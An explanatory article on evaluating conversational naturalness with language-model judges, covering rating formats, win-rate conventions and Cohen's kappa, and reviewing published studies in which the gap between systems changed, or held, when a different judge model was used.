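# When a Naturalness Gap Depends on Which Language Model Is the Judge

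## What a naturalness rating is and how a language model gives one

In the evaluation of computer-generated language, naturalness is how much a text or conversation reads like something a person would plausibly say in that situation. Chatbot developers want to know how natural their products sound, and so do researchers who build user simulators, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation so that a team can test a chatbot without recruiting people. For decades, researchers asked human raters to assess naturalness. Since 2023, they have increasingly asked a language model instead, usually called a judge.

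Suppose a team has two systems, X and Y, and each holds 200 conversations. Judge A, a language model, rates all 400 for naturalness and gives X the higher average. A colleague then has judge B, a model from another developer, rate the same conversations with the same instructions, and finds no difference. The gap is the difference in average rating between two systems under one judge, so the team has a gap under A and none under B. The gap may be judge-dependent, meaning that its size or direction differs between judges by more than chance explains. The two judges' results may also differ by chance, and the team needs the individual ratings as well as the averages to tell which is the case.

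### What the word has covered

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) sorted out the definitions used in 165 papers from the main conferences on natural language generation, the field that studies software for producing text. They defined naturalness as the degree to which a text is "likely to be used by a native speaker in the given context/situation".

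How natural a message is depends a good deal on the situation. Someone messaging a pharmacy could write "I should like to enquire as to the hours during which you are open on Sunday." That message is fluent (it flows), coherent (its content fits together) and human-like (a human could have written it), but hardly anybody would send it. "u open sunday?" is more natural. A rater asked only which message is better might still choose the first, because they could base that choice on politeness, grammar or anything else.

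*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) also separates naturalness from appropriateness. A text is unnatural if it is unlikely to occur in a given situation, and inappropriate if it should not occur there. Swearing at a helpline, for example, is natural but inappropriate. The taxonomy divides human-likeness into likeness to a native speaker and unlikeness to AI. These differ for second-language speakers, whose writing can be unlike AI output without being like a native speaker's. The same distinction matters in rating synthetic speech. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners took accent into account when they rated the naturalness of synthetic voices. Asking about human-likeness instead reduced the influence of accent and still separated better systems from worse ones.

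Most papers are much less careful than this. Howcroft and colleagues counted 478 separate evaluations under 204 criterion names, which they reduced to 71 distinct criteria. Papers used "naturalness" for six different things, including clarity, human-likeness, and a blend of naturalness with grammar, and "fluency" for fifteen. They gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and omitted the question that raters saw for 311. These counts are somewhat uncertain. In a trial round, nine of the researchers independently labelled the same ten papers, and their agreement on which criterion each evaluation assessed was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the papers gave them so little information. But individual cases also show the confusion. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, quote one paper that defines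 "language naturalness" as grammatical, fluent text, and another that gives essentially the same definition to "coherence". Four years later Belz, Mille and colleagues, in *QCET*, found researchers still using widely differing names and definitions.

Instructions to judges have the same problem. The prompt in *NormGenesis* (2025) combines idiom, tone, smooth turn-taking, awkward phrasing and robotic style into a single score from 1 to 5. *clem:todd* (2025) defines naturalness as resemblance to a human. A speaker that keeps repeating itself gets a 1, and one that the judge cannot tell from a person gets a 5. The rubric in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) lowers the score to 3 for text that sounds overly formal or like a textbook. Human raters for *SpokenUS* (2026), a spoken user simulator, rated naturalness by voice quality, rhythm and intonation, which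 have little to do with word choice.

A call-centre script is natural by the definition of Howcroft and colleagues, because call-centre workers do talk that way, but it would lose marks for templated phrasing under the emotional-support rubric. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of user simulators, states that realism depends on the situation, since what sounds realistic in open-ended chat may be unrealistic from a person looking for information. Judges A and B had the same instructions, but if those instructions said only "rate the naturalness", each model had to supply the rest of the definition itself, and their definitions may have differed.

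### From a conversation to a number

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of such a prompt: the task instructions, the criterion, the text to assess, the answer format and sometimes a role for the model to adopt. In the *NormGenesis* prompt, that role is "professional dataset auditor".

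*Incorporating Formulaicness in the Automatic Evaluation of Naturalness* (Calò, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example of a rating prompt. The sentences to be rated express logical formulae in English. Most were generated by software, and they are often stilted. The prompt begins with the definition from Howcroft and colleagues, then tells the model to rate each sentence from 0 to 100 on structure alone, ignoring truth and meaning. It shows three sentences with the ratings 10, 55 and 95, and ends with the new sentence, the word "Rating:" and a blank. A language model works by continuing text, so it produces a number next.

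A short program then extracts that number from the reply. Some replies contain no usable number, because the model refuses or writes a paragraph of commentary. Gao and colleagues regard this as a fault of early models that has largely disappeared in more advanced ones, but when it happens the researcher has to decide how to handle it, and the choice affects the result. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human raters and replaced every invalid reply with a randomly drawn rating. This keeps the number of ratings equal across models, but if a model often refuses, it also moves that model's agreement with people closer to chance.

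Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Researchers either switch the randomness off or ask several times and average the ratings. The gap is $\bar r_X-\bar r_Y$, where $\bar r_X$ is the mean rating of X's 200 conversations and $\bar r_Y$ is the mean for Y.

An average rating can hide the fact that a judge barely distinguishes between sentences. Calò and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which tended to repeat the same ratings. Three of the sentences they picked out for inspection all received 0.95 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, although human raters had given them averages of 2.65, 3.96 and 4.88 out of 7. The number may have come from the prompt, where the example of a natural sentence was rated 95. A judge that bunches its ratings like this will tend to shrink even a real gap between two systems.

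### Scores, pairs and win rates

The ratings described so far are pointwise, meaning the judge scores one conversation on its own. In pairwise comparison, the prompt instead contains two conversations, ideally on the same task, and the judge chooses the more natural one. Researchers commonly run each pair twice with the order swapped, since position alone can change the choice. Some prompts let the judge answer "tie".

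The summary figure for pairwise comparison is the win rate. If a system has $w$ wins, $l$ losses and $t$ ties, then counting each tie as half a win gives

$$W=\frac{w+\tfrac{1}{2}t}{w+l+t}$$

and the gap is the distance of $W$ from 50%. Take 100 comparisons with 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties. The formula gives 57.5%. If the researcher throws the ties away, the win rate is 45/75, or 60%. If ties count as failures to win, it is 45%, and the better system appears to be losing. All three conventions are defensible, but a win rate means little until the text around it says which one applies.

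The choice between pointwise and pairwise rating can change which system comes out ahead. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on the same pairs of answers in both formats. Pointwise, the mean difference between the answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly above the other. Pairwise, both judges still picked winners, and on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated. Both models were old by 2026, and a stronger judge may well be more consistent, but any judge that must choose will pick a winner even when it has no basis for preferring either answer.

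Pairwise judging also seems easier to distort. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that judges favor but that do not improve an answer. About 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% for pointwise scores. Pointwise scores may be steadier partly because they are coarse, so a small influence may not move a 4 to a 5. The evidence is also mixed. Gao and colleagues cite work in which medium-sized models judged better by comparison than by scoring, and other work in which the best format varied with the model. A pairwise result is good evidence of a gap's direction if it holds up when repeated, but it is poor evidence of the gap's size.

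### Cohen's kappa

When two judges rate the same conversations, the obvious measure of agreement is the share on which they match. That share flatters them if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Here are two judges who each label the same 100 conversations "natural" or "not natural" (invented numbers, unrelated to X and Y):

| | Second judge: natural | Second judge: not natural | Total |
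|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: natural | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First judge: not natural | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They match on 60 + 15 = 75 conversations, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. Now suppose each judge had handed out the same number of labels blindly. Both would say "natural" with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and "not natural" with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which makes the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, equal to 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the judges actually fill:

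$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.375$$

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If the second judge had called all 100 conversations natural, it would have matched the first judge 75% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.

Bavaresco and colleagues used kappa to measure how well model judges agreed with people on yes-or-no and other categorical questions. Among the six models that nearly always gave a valid answer, GPT-4o had the highest average kappa over the datasets, at 0.28, and the lowest average was 0.10. On one set of chat replies, all six models scored between −0.03 and 0.05, while individual human raters reached 0.58 against the pooled human verdict.

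On a scale from 1 to 5, the basic form of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which is why Bavaresco and colleagues switched to a rank correlation for graded ratings. Kappa also doesn't directly measure the gap between X and Y. If one judge scores every conversation exactly one point lower than another, their scores never match, so kappa is zero or below, but both judges give the same gap. A judge's tendency to score everything lower or higher is called severity.

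### Measuring without an answer key

If a judge is equally severe with two systems, its severity cancels when one system's average rating is subtracted from the other's. An error that affects only one system's ratings does not cancel, and it is hard to detect when the ratings are for naturalness. Belz and colleagues, in their 2020 classification, explain why by distinguishing correctness from goodness. Grammaticality is a matter of correctness, so a text with no grammatical errors cannot be more grammatical. For goodness, there is no general rule for deciding when a text is as good as it can be, only a way to decide which of two texts is better. The 2025 taxonomy classifies naturalness as a type of goodness. Many different replies to the pharmacy's customer would be natural, and no list of them exists to check a judge's ratings against.

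A judge's score is a measurement, and it can be wrong. A thermometer maker can check a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known, but a researcher has no such fixed reference for naturalness. The researcher must compare the judge with other fallible measures, chiefly human raters, who disagree about naturalness among themselves.

Studies comparing language-model judges with human raters have found middling agreement. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected the correlations between the two that 70 papers had reported (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, which are closely related to naturalness, the median was near 0.4 or lower, with a wide spread. Calò and colleagues got 0.39 for naturalness. A correlation of that size means that the judge's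 scores partly reflect something people also notice, but most of the variation in them comes from elsewhere.

### Judges since 2023

Before 2023, automatic evaluation mostly used formulas such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. Such formulas measure naturalness poorly, since a natural reply may share no words with the reference. Gao and colleagues date the use of prompted language models as judges to 2023, when researchers had ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT score stories from 1 to 5 and found the results consistent with expert ratings. Widely used set-ups such as MT-Bench and G-Eval followed that year. Developers later trained models specially for judging, including Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes as a response to the imperfect match between general models and human preference.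 Researchers still prompt general-purpose models as judges, though they now use newer ones.

The biggest change has been in how widely language models are used as judges. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers, using language models to read them and checking a sample by hand. The share of papers using a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used a language model as a judge, 254 explicitly compared it with human ratings.

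Some recent work includes more checks. Hathidara and colleagues, for instance, swap judges and run controls in which both sides of the comparison are human, so the judge should find no difference. Older results are harder to correct because, as Bavaresco and colleagues point out, a company can retrain or retire a commercial model at any time, and then nobody can repeat the measurement, including the team that published it.

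## Published comparisons in which the gap changed with the judge, or did not

Judges A and B are invented, but several research teams have had more than one language model rate the same real systems. Some gaps shrank or reversed under a different judge, while others persisted, sometimes in the same study.

### A simulator's margin over real users

MirrorBench, the test of user simulators by Hathidara and colleagues, starts from real people's conversations with a chatbot. A language model summarises what each person wanted and how they behaved. The simulator then plays a user who fits the summary, while a chatbot replies along the lines of the original conversation. Each real conversation has a simulated counterpart, and a judge scores the user's side in three ways.

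For the GTEval measure, the judge reads the simulated conversation alongside the real one and rates from 0 to 1 how similar the two users are in tone, style and naturalness.

For Pairwise Indistinguishability, the judge reads both conversations without labels and picks the one whose user sounds more human. It judges each pair three times, in random order. The simulator's margin over real users is its win rate minus 0.5, with ties counted as half a win, so a margin of zero means the judge picks the simulator as often as the person.

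For Rubric-and-Reason, the judge reads only the simulated conversation and a description of realistic user behaviour. It answers yes or no twice, and the score is the share of yes answers.

To see how much the judge matters, the researchers varied the judge while keeping one simulator, GPT-4o, and one dataset, 195 conversations from the public collection ChatbotArena. The simulator's margin over real users was clearly positive when GPT-4o or GPT-5 judged, but near zero or negative when Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A team with only one judge would have reported that the simulator sounds more human than humans do if that judge was GPT-5, and a draw if it was Claude. (In another experiment in the same paper, with the same simulator, dataset and Claude judge, the win rate was 0.499.) The other two measures also changed with the judge. GTEval scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, with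 GPT-4o giving the highest, and Rubric-and-Reason scores were 0.96 to 0.98 under the two OpenAI judges and 0.79 to 0.82 under the others.

The differences between judges in GTEval and Rubric-and-Reason could arise because one judge scores every simulator lower by the same amount, which wouldn't change the gap between two simulators. A pairwise judge can't do this, because whenever it doesn't pick the simulator, it picks the real user or declares a tie. The change in the pairwise margin therefore means that the judges disagree about the gap between the simulator and real people.

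Rerunning the evaluation with the same judge changed the scores much less than switching judges did. Hathidara and colleagues repeated it for three simulators on four datasets with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. They report the standard deviation of the GTEval score, which is roughly how far a typical run lies from the average. It was at most 0.016, and for GPT-4o on ChatbotArena it was zero to three decimal places. GTEval scores from different judges were about 0.36 apart, more than twenty times the largest standard deviation. The researchers describe the pairwise results as nearly flat across seeds. Replacing the chatbot the simulators talked to also made little difference, and the order of the simulators changed only once, on GTEval.

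So the disagreement isn't noise from rerunning the program. But every run used the same conversations, so the seeds don't show how much the results depend on which conversations the researchers drew. Hathidara and colleagues also conclude from the judge swap that changing the judge can change the order of models. That may well be true, but the swap covered only one simulator, and showing a change in order requires at least two.

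It is also unclear which judges had the margin right. The researchers checked only the Claude judge against human raters, and its pairwise scores correlated with theirs at 0.53 to 0.67, depending on the simulator and dataset. A correlation shows whether the judge and the raters tend to score the same conversations high. It would be just as large if Claude shifted every score by the same small amount towards the real user, so it can't show which score means that the simulator and the real user are equally natural.

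The choice of measure can also reverse a gap when the judge stays the same. Under the Claude judge on ChatbotArena, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 4 Sonnet as a simulator on GTEval (0.554 to 0.446) but lower on the pairwise measure (0.499 to 0.652). GTEval measures how closely a simulator resembles one particular user, while the pairwise measure tests whether it sounds human. Two teams using different judges and different measures could easily blame the judges for a disagreement caused by the measures.

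### Three judges and eight people on the same group chats

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, using casual group chats. Six language models wrote conversations on ten topics, such as planning a heist, embarrassing stories and plant-based diets. Each chat had three characters and up to twelve messages. A single model wrote all the characters' lines in each chat, with instructions to keep messages under about 20 words and to use fillers and slang where they fit.

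Six models make 15 pairings, and with ten topics that gives 150 comparisons. Each model takes part in 50 of them. Eight graduate students compared the conversations without knowing which model had written them, and three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, did the same. All of them answered three questions about each pair:

- which conversation sounds more like something real people would say in everyday life (naturalness),
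- which is more interesting, lively or pleasant to read (engagingness),
- which group they would rather go on chatting with (overall preference).

They could answer "tie" to any of the questions. The prompt also told the judges to ignore length and to consider a tie if the quality was close. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a model won if the judge picked it both times or in most of three runs.

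The main results are for overall preference. Each figure is the percentage of a model's 50 comparisons that it won, and ties do not count as wins.

| Model that wrote the chat | Human raters | Llama 3.3 judge | Gemini 3 Flash judge | GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 86 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 40 | 84 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44 | 66 | 58 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 38 | 36 | 28 |
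| GPT-OSS 120B | 46 | 52 | 12 | 42 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18 | 18 | 14 | 20 |

The lead between two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, changed with the judge. Gemma led 66 to 40 under the Llama judge, but Gemini 3 Pro led 84 to 58 under the Gemini judge and 70 to 40 under GPT-5.2. The human raters had the two models at 46 and 44, a difference of one win, since each comparison is worth two points. These are win rates against all five opponents, so they don't show which model won when the two met directly.

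The Llama judge disagrees with the others in that example, but in the comparison of GPT-OSS 120B with Llama 3.3, the Gemini judge does. GPT-OSS 120B wins by 14 points under both the Llama and GPT-5.2 judges and by 10 among the human raters, but loses by 24 under the Gemini judge. If the human raters are right, a researcher who had compared these two models using only the Gemini judge would have found a large gap in the wrong direction.

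This happened even though the judges mostly agreed with each other. Their average kappa was 0.68, far above anything the human raters reached. The mix of comparisons probably explains this. All three judges put GPT-5.1 at the top and Qwen at or near the bottom, and 90 of the 150 comparisons include at least one of those two models. Agreement on these easy cases raises kappa but leaves plenty of room for disagreement about the models in the middle. The Llama and Gemini judges' win counts differ enough that they must have disagreed on at least 27 of the 150 verdicts. Nearly all of the net difference comes from Gemini 3 Pro winning more and GPT-OSS winning less under the Gemini judge.

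This table measures overall preference, not naturalness. Samanta and colleagues report "similar trends" for naturalness, and their appendix gives the naturalness verdicts on two sample pairs of chats. In one pair, all three judges found GPT-5.1's chat more natural than Llama 3.3's, while the human verdict favored Llama's. In the other, the Gemini judge found GPT-5.1's chat more natural than Gemma 3's, the GPT-5.2 and Llama judges found Gemma's more natural, and the human verdict was a tie. All three judges still preferred GPT-5.1's chat overall, including the two that found Gemma's more natural. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a preference gap shouldn't be reported as a naturalness gap.

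### How far the judges were from the human raters

Samanta and colleagues conclude that language-model judges agree with people at a near-random level and greatly overrate GPT-5.1, but both conclusions need some correction.

They stress that people preferred GPT-5.1 only 44% of the time, while the GPT-5.2 judge preferred it 100% of the time. The 44% makes GPT-5.1 look less popular than it was, because the raters called about a fifth of the comparisons ties and a tie counts for neither side. The six human win rates average 39% as a result, whereas each judge's average 50%, as they must when every comparison has a winner. GPT-5.1 was five points above the human average. If its share of ties was typical, it won about 56% of the comparisons in which the raters had a favourite.

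The judges still rated GPT-5.1 far more highly, at 36 to 50 points above their average. But people did not dislike it, and its third place in their ranking means little because four models scored between 44% and 46%. With 50 comparisons per model, chance could easily move any of those scores by ten points.

The agreement figures have a similar problem. The judges gave the same answer as the human raters in 46.0% (Llama), 47.3% (GPT-5.2) and 49.3% (Gemini) of comparisons, which Samanta and colleagues call no better than chance because a coin would get 50%. A coin would in fact do worse. Suppose the judge never answers "tie" and the raters do so 21% of the time. The two can match only on the remaining 79%, and a coin gets half of those right:

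$$p_e \approx 0.79\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.395$$

Chance agreement is therefore about 40%. The paper's kappas (0.113 for Llama, 0.140 for GPT-5.2 and 0.175 for Gemini) imply the same figure. All three would be negative if chance agreement were 50%.

The table implies that the raters had a favourite in 117 comparisons. The judges picked that favourite in roughly 59% to 63% of them, which is weak agreement but better than guessing.

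The human raters' kappa with each other was 0.29. With the same share of ties, they would give identical answers about 54% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% between judges and people. The difference in kappa suggests that the judges were using different standards. Samanta and colleagues also take it as proof that the task's ambiguity isn't to blame, but people who match only about 54% of the time clearly found the task ambiguous.

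Ties account for part of the difference. Two of the judges never called a tie, and the third called only one. A judge that always picked the raters' favourite but never answered "tie" would reach a kappa of only about 0.65. The counting rule may also have removed some ties, since a judge whose pick changed with the order could still produce a winner over three runs.

The number of comparisons is unclear. The introduction gives 150, but the abstract and the agreement results give 319. The agreement rates match 69, 71 and 74 out of 150, whereas no whole number out of 319 rounds to 46.0% or 49.3%. The larger number may count individual human ratings, at about two per comparison, but the paper doesn't explain it. 150 is therefore the better number for estimating the uncertainty of these results, though the comparisons come from only ten topics. *Style over Substance*, a conference presentation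 by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, reports nearly the same range of kappas, but it is by the same team, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Transplanted speakers and shuffled messages

All three judges favored GPT-5.1. It may write better conversations, or the judges may be biased toward its style regardless of the conversation's quality. Samanta and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two experiments, each on ten topics with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 as judges.

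In the first, which they call a transplant, they took a chat among three Llama 3.3 characters and had GPT-5.1 write one of the characters instead. Mixing two styles might make a conversation less consistent, so a judge that values consistency should mark it down. Both judges preferred the mixed chat to the all-Llama chat on all ten topics. They then preferred an all-GPT-5.1 chat to the mixed one, again on all ten. Human raters showed no such pattern:

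| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| All-Llama v mixed | mixed wins 100% | 33.3% v 37.5%, 29.2% ties |
| All-GPT-5.1 v mixed | all-GPT-5.1 wins 100% | 38.1% v 38.1%, 23.8% ties |

Ten out of ten is strong evidence of a preference, since a judge choosing at random would favour the mixed chat every time only about once in a thousand tries. It is weaker evidence of the reason, because if GPT-5.1 simply wrote better messages, a judge with good taste would also prefer chats that contained more of them. The human result counts against this explanation, but its percentages fit 24 ratings for one comparison and 21 for the other, too few to rule out a moderate human preference for GPT-5.1's messages. Those messages were also the longest of the six models', averaging 31 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 21 for Llama, so the experiment can't separate style from length.

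In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1's chats, so that replies no longer followed the messages they answered. They compared these with intact chats by Qwen 3 30B. Both judges chose the shuffled GPT-5.1 chat on all ten topics.

This is a striking result for a test of how natural a *conversation* is, since nobody talks in shuffled order. But Qwen was also the weakest of the six models among the human raters, with 18%. The experiment shows that shuffling did too little damage to make GPT-5.1 lose to a weak opponent. It doesn't establish Samanta and colleagues' suggestion that the judges were insensitive to order. Comparing each GPT-5.1 chat with its own shuffled version would test that directly, and human ratings of the shuffled chats would show how much shuffling should affect the judgments.

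### Studies in which one gap held and another did not

Changing the judge doesn't affect every gap in a study equally. The clearest example is in *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a voice system for managers to rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated employee. The paper compares two versions of the system. One uses Nova Sonic 2, an Amazon model that takes in speech and produces speech directly. The other, called the cascaded version, turns speech into text, has Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the reply, and turns the reply into speech.

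The researchers ran both versions through the same 148 scenarios. Four judges then read the transcripts and scored the simulated employee on nine qualities, using a 5-point scale. Wu and colleagues publish the size of each gap in three bands:

| Quality | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nova Pro | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | over 1.5 | over 1.5 | over 1.5 | over 1.5 |
| Role adherence | over 1.5 | over 1.5 | over 1.5 | over 1.5 |
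| Language pattern | over 1.5 | under 0.5 | over 1.5 | over 1.5 |
| Directive compliance | over 1.5 | under 0.5 | over 1.5 | over 1.5 |
| Feedback reception | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–1.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Timeline pushback | under 0.5 | 0.5–1.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Authority response | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Initial reaction | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
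| Stakeholder response | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

The cascaded version leads by more than 1.5 points under all four judges on authenticity, the quality closest to naturalness. On language pattern, its lead is just as large under three judges but almost disappears under Nova Pro. Bands can exaggerate small differences, because gaps of 0.45 and 0.55 fall in different bands. This may fully explain the differences between judges on timeline pushback and authority response. It can't explain those on language pattern and directive compliance, where the gap under Nova Pro is at least one point smaller than under the other judges.

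Nova Pro may favor Nova Sonic 2 because they belong to the same family, but any such preference would have to be selective, since Nova Pro also scored Nova Sonic 2 more than 1.5 points behind on authenticity. The Claude judge could be biased the other way, because a Claude model wrote the cascaded version's replies. The large gaps also appeared with MiniMax and GLM, which are related to neither system. Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in the cascaded version, and scores on eight of the nine qualities stayed within one point either way. They conclude that the advantage comes from the cascaded design and not from the particular model. But Haiku is also a Claude model, so the Claude judge could still be favoring its own family.

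The human ratings don't show whether Nova Pro or the other three judges were right about language pattern. Three people scored 54 of the conversations on six of the qualities, including language pattern and authenticity, without knowing which system had produced them. Their kappa with "the LLM judge" was 0.81, higher than the 0.67 they reached with each other. Wu and colleagues report the 0.81 for all six qualities together and don't give separate figures for each judge. The four judges' agreement among themselves was only 0.41, so they probably didn't all match people that well.

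An older study also found a mixture of stable and unstable gaps. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing artificial job interviews. Either a language model writes the whole interview from one prompt, or two copies of it play interviewer and candidate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each generated interviews both ways, based on 100 real job histories. The same two models then served as judges, deciding which interview in each pair was less likely to be AI-generated or calling a tie. This criterion is close to, but not quite, naturalness, which many researchers use to mean human-likeness.

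The win rates below again count a tie as a failure to win:

| Comparison | GPT-4o judge | Llama 3.3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts v one prompt | 71% v 2% | 86% v 3% |
| Llama v GPT-4o as writer, two-prompt interviews | 62% v 49% | 81% v 54% |
| Llama v GPT-4o as writer, all interviews | 33% v 36% | 43% v 39% |

Both judges overwhelmingly favoured the two-prompt interviews. Both also gave Llama's two-prompt interviews a higher win rate than GPT-4o's, by 13 points under one judge and 27 under the other. Over all interviews, each judge put its own model slightly ahead. De Baer and colleagues reasonably treat these overall figures as showing no real difference between the two writers. But a team that ran only the overall comparison, with only one judge, might have reported a small advantage that the other judge would have reversed.

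The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, agreed on individual verdicts much less often than the headline result might suggest. They gave the same verdict only 30.5% of the time when GPT-4o's two-prompt interviews were compared with Llama's, and 76.5% of the time in the comparison where they agreed most. One reason is that GPT-4o called ties in 32% of comparisons, against 17% for Llama.

De Baer and colleagues also report that the judges agreed at least 86.5% of the time when a tie counts as agreeing with any answer. This rule is generous, since a judge that always answered "tie" would agree perfectly with every other judge, but the result does show that the judges seldom picked opposite winners. They disagreed mostly over whether to name a winner at all, so the two-prompt advantage could hold under both judges despite much disagreement about individual interviews. No human rated the interviews,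 so the study doesn't show whether people would see the gap.

### Rankings that held

Sometimes a whole ranking stays the same when the judge changes. *ANTHRODIAL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models behave like people in private messages. The models decide when to write, when to follow up and when to let a conversation end. The judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions rather than giving a general impression. The questions include whether a message avoids the tone of an assistant and whether a speaker asks again about something they already know.

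For their everyday Chinese chats, Liu and colleagues had a second judge and human raters score 50 dialogues per model. The main judge was Qwen3.5-397B and the second was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two judges ranked the models identically. The researchers also compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ models,

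$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Every pair of raters, humans included, reached at least 0.80. Seven models form 21 pairs, so no two rankings can have differed on more than two of them.

Family preference didn't decide the top places. The Qwen and DeepSeek judges both put Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash first and second, although models from both judges' families were tested. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, came last. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller models' poor results, especially this one's, to repetition, malformed output and admissions of being an AI, which are hard for any judge to miss.

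But a ranking keeps only the order, so tau can be 1 even if one judge's gaps are twice as large as the other's. The ranking is also based on an overall score, in which chat naturalness is one of ten qualities and has a weight of about one eighth. The judges' naturalness scores could therefore differ quite a lot and still produce the same order.

Two other studies compared a single judge with people, which tests whether people also see the gap, but not whether it depends on the choice of judge. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) studied coding assistants that have to find out what a user wants through conversation. It tested twelve systems, each combining one of four language models with one of three sets of agent software. Gemma 4 31B rated every dialogue from 1 to 3 for naturalness, and people rated 30 dialogues per system on the same scale.

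The judge's weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.70, with a two-point disagreement penalised four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The human ratings showed a statistically significant difference (one that chance would rarely produce) in 42 of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve systems, and the judge put all 42 in the same order as the raters did. Leaving out the close pairs makes the test easier, but King and Flanigan also report that the judge and raters ranked all twelve systems identically on the dialogues that both had rated.

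King and Flanigan's definition of naturalness probably helped the judge. They define it as how easy an assistant is to understand and converse with, which is narrower and more practical than sounding like a plausible person. The systems with low scores also had obvious faults. Assistants built on the model Devstral never replied to the user in 23% to 34% of dialogues, and those built on GPT-5 often failed to end the conversation properly or repeated parts of their hidden instructions. The same judge did less well on coherence, meaning whether the assistant steered the dialogue logically towards a solution. Kappa fell to 0.51, and the judge got the order right for 43 of the 51 pairs that the human ratings separated. It missed or reversed the difference in the other eight.

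In the other study, the gap grew during the conversation. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people rate replies in a negotiation exercise of 23 turns. For each turn, a human had written one reply and a specially trained Llama 3 model another. On a naturalness scale from 1 to 3, the model's replies lost about 0.021 points per turn relative to the human-written ones, or nearly half a point by the end. Ratings of only the opening turns could therefore have shown little or no gap.

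Lu and colleagues report that a Gemini 2.0 Flash judge aligned strongly with the human raters and that its ratings showed the same widening gap in quality. However, they chose the judging method that best matched the human ratings, and a match selected this way tends to look better than it would on new ratings.

### Whether the stable gaps have something in common

Small gaps seem more likely than large ones to change direction with the judge, since a small shift in the judge's standards is enough to reverse them. De Baer and colleagues' 70-point gap between prompting methods held, while the difference of a few points between writers reversed. In the group chats, the judges agreed about GPT-5.1 and roughly about Qwen, but disagreed about the models in between. However, a large gap under one judge may not hold under another judge or with human raters. The language-pattern gap in Conversation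 Coach was over 1.5 points on a 5-point scale under three judges but nearly vanished under the fourth. GPT-5.1's lead in the group chats was very large under every judge, yet human raters put it level with three other models.

Obvious faults may also explain why judges agree. A coding assistant that never replies or a chat partner that keeps repeating itself will seem unnatural to any judge. This explanation fits Dialogue-SWEBench and the bottom of the AnthroDial ranking. It doesn't clearly fit the job interviews, where De Baer and colleagues describe no comparable fault. None of these studies repaired the faults to see whether the judges would then disagree.

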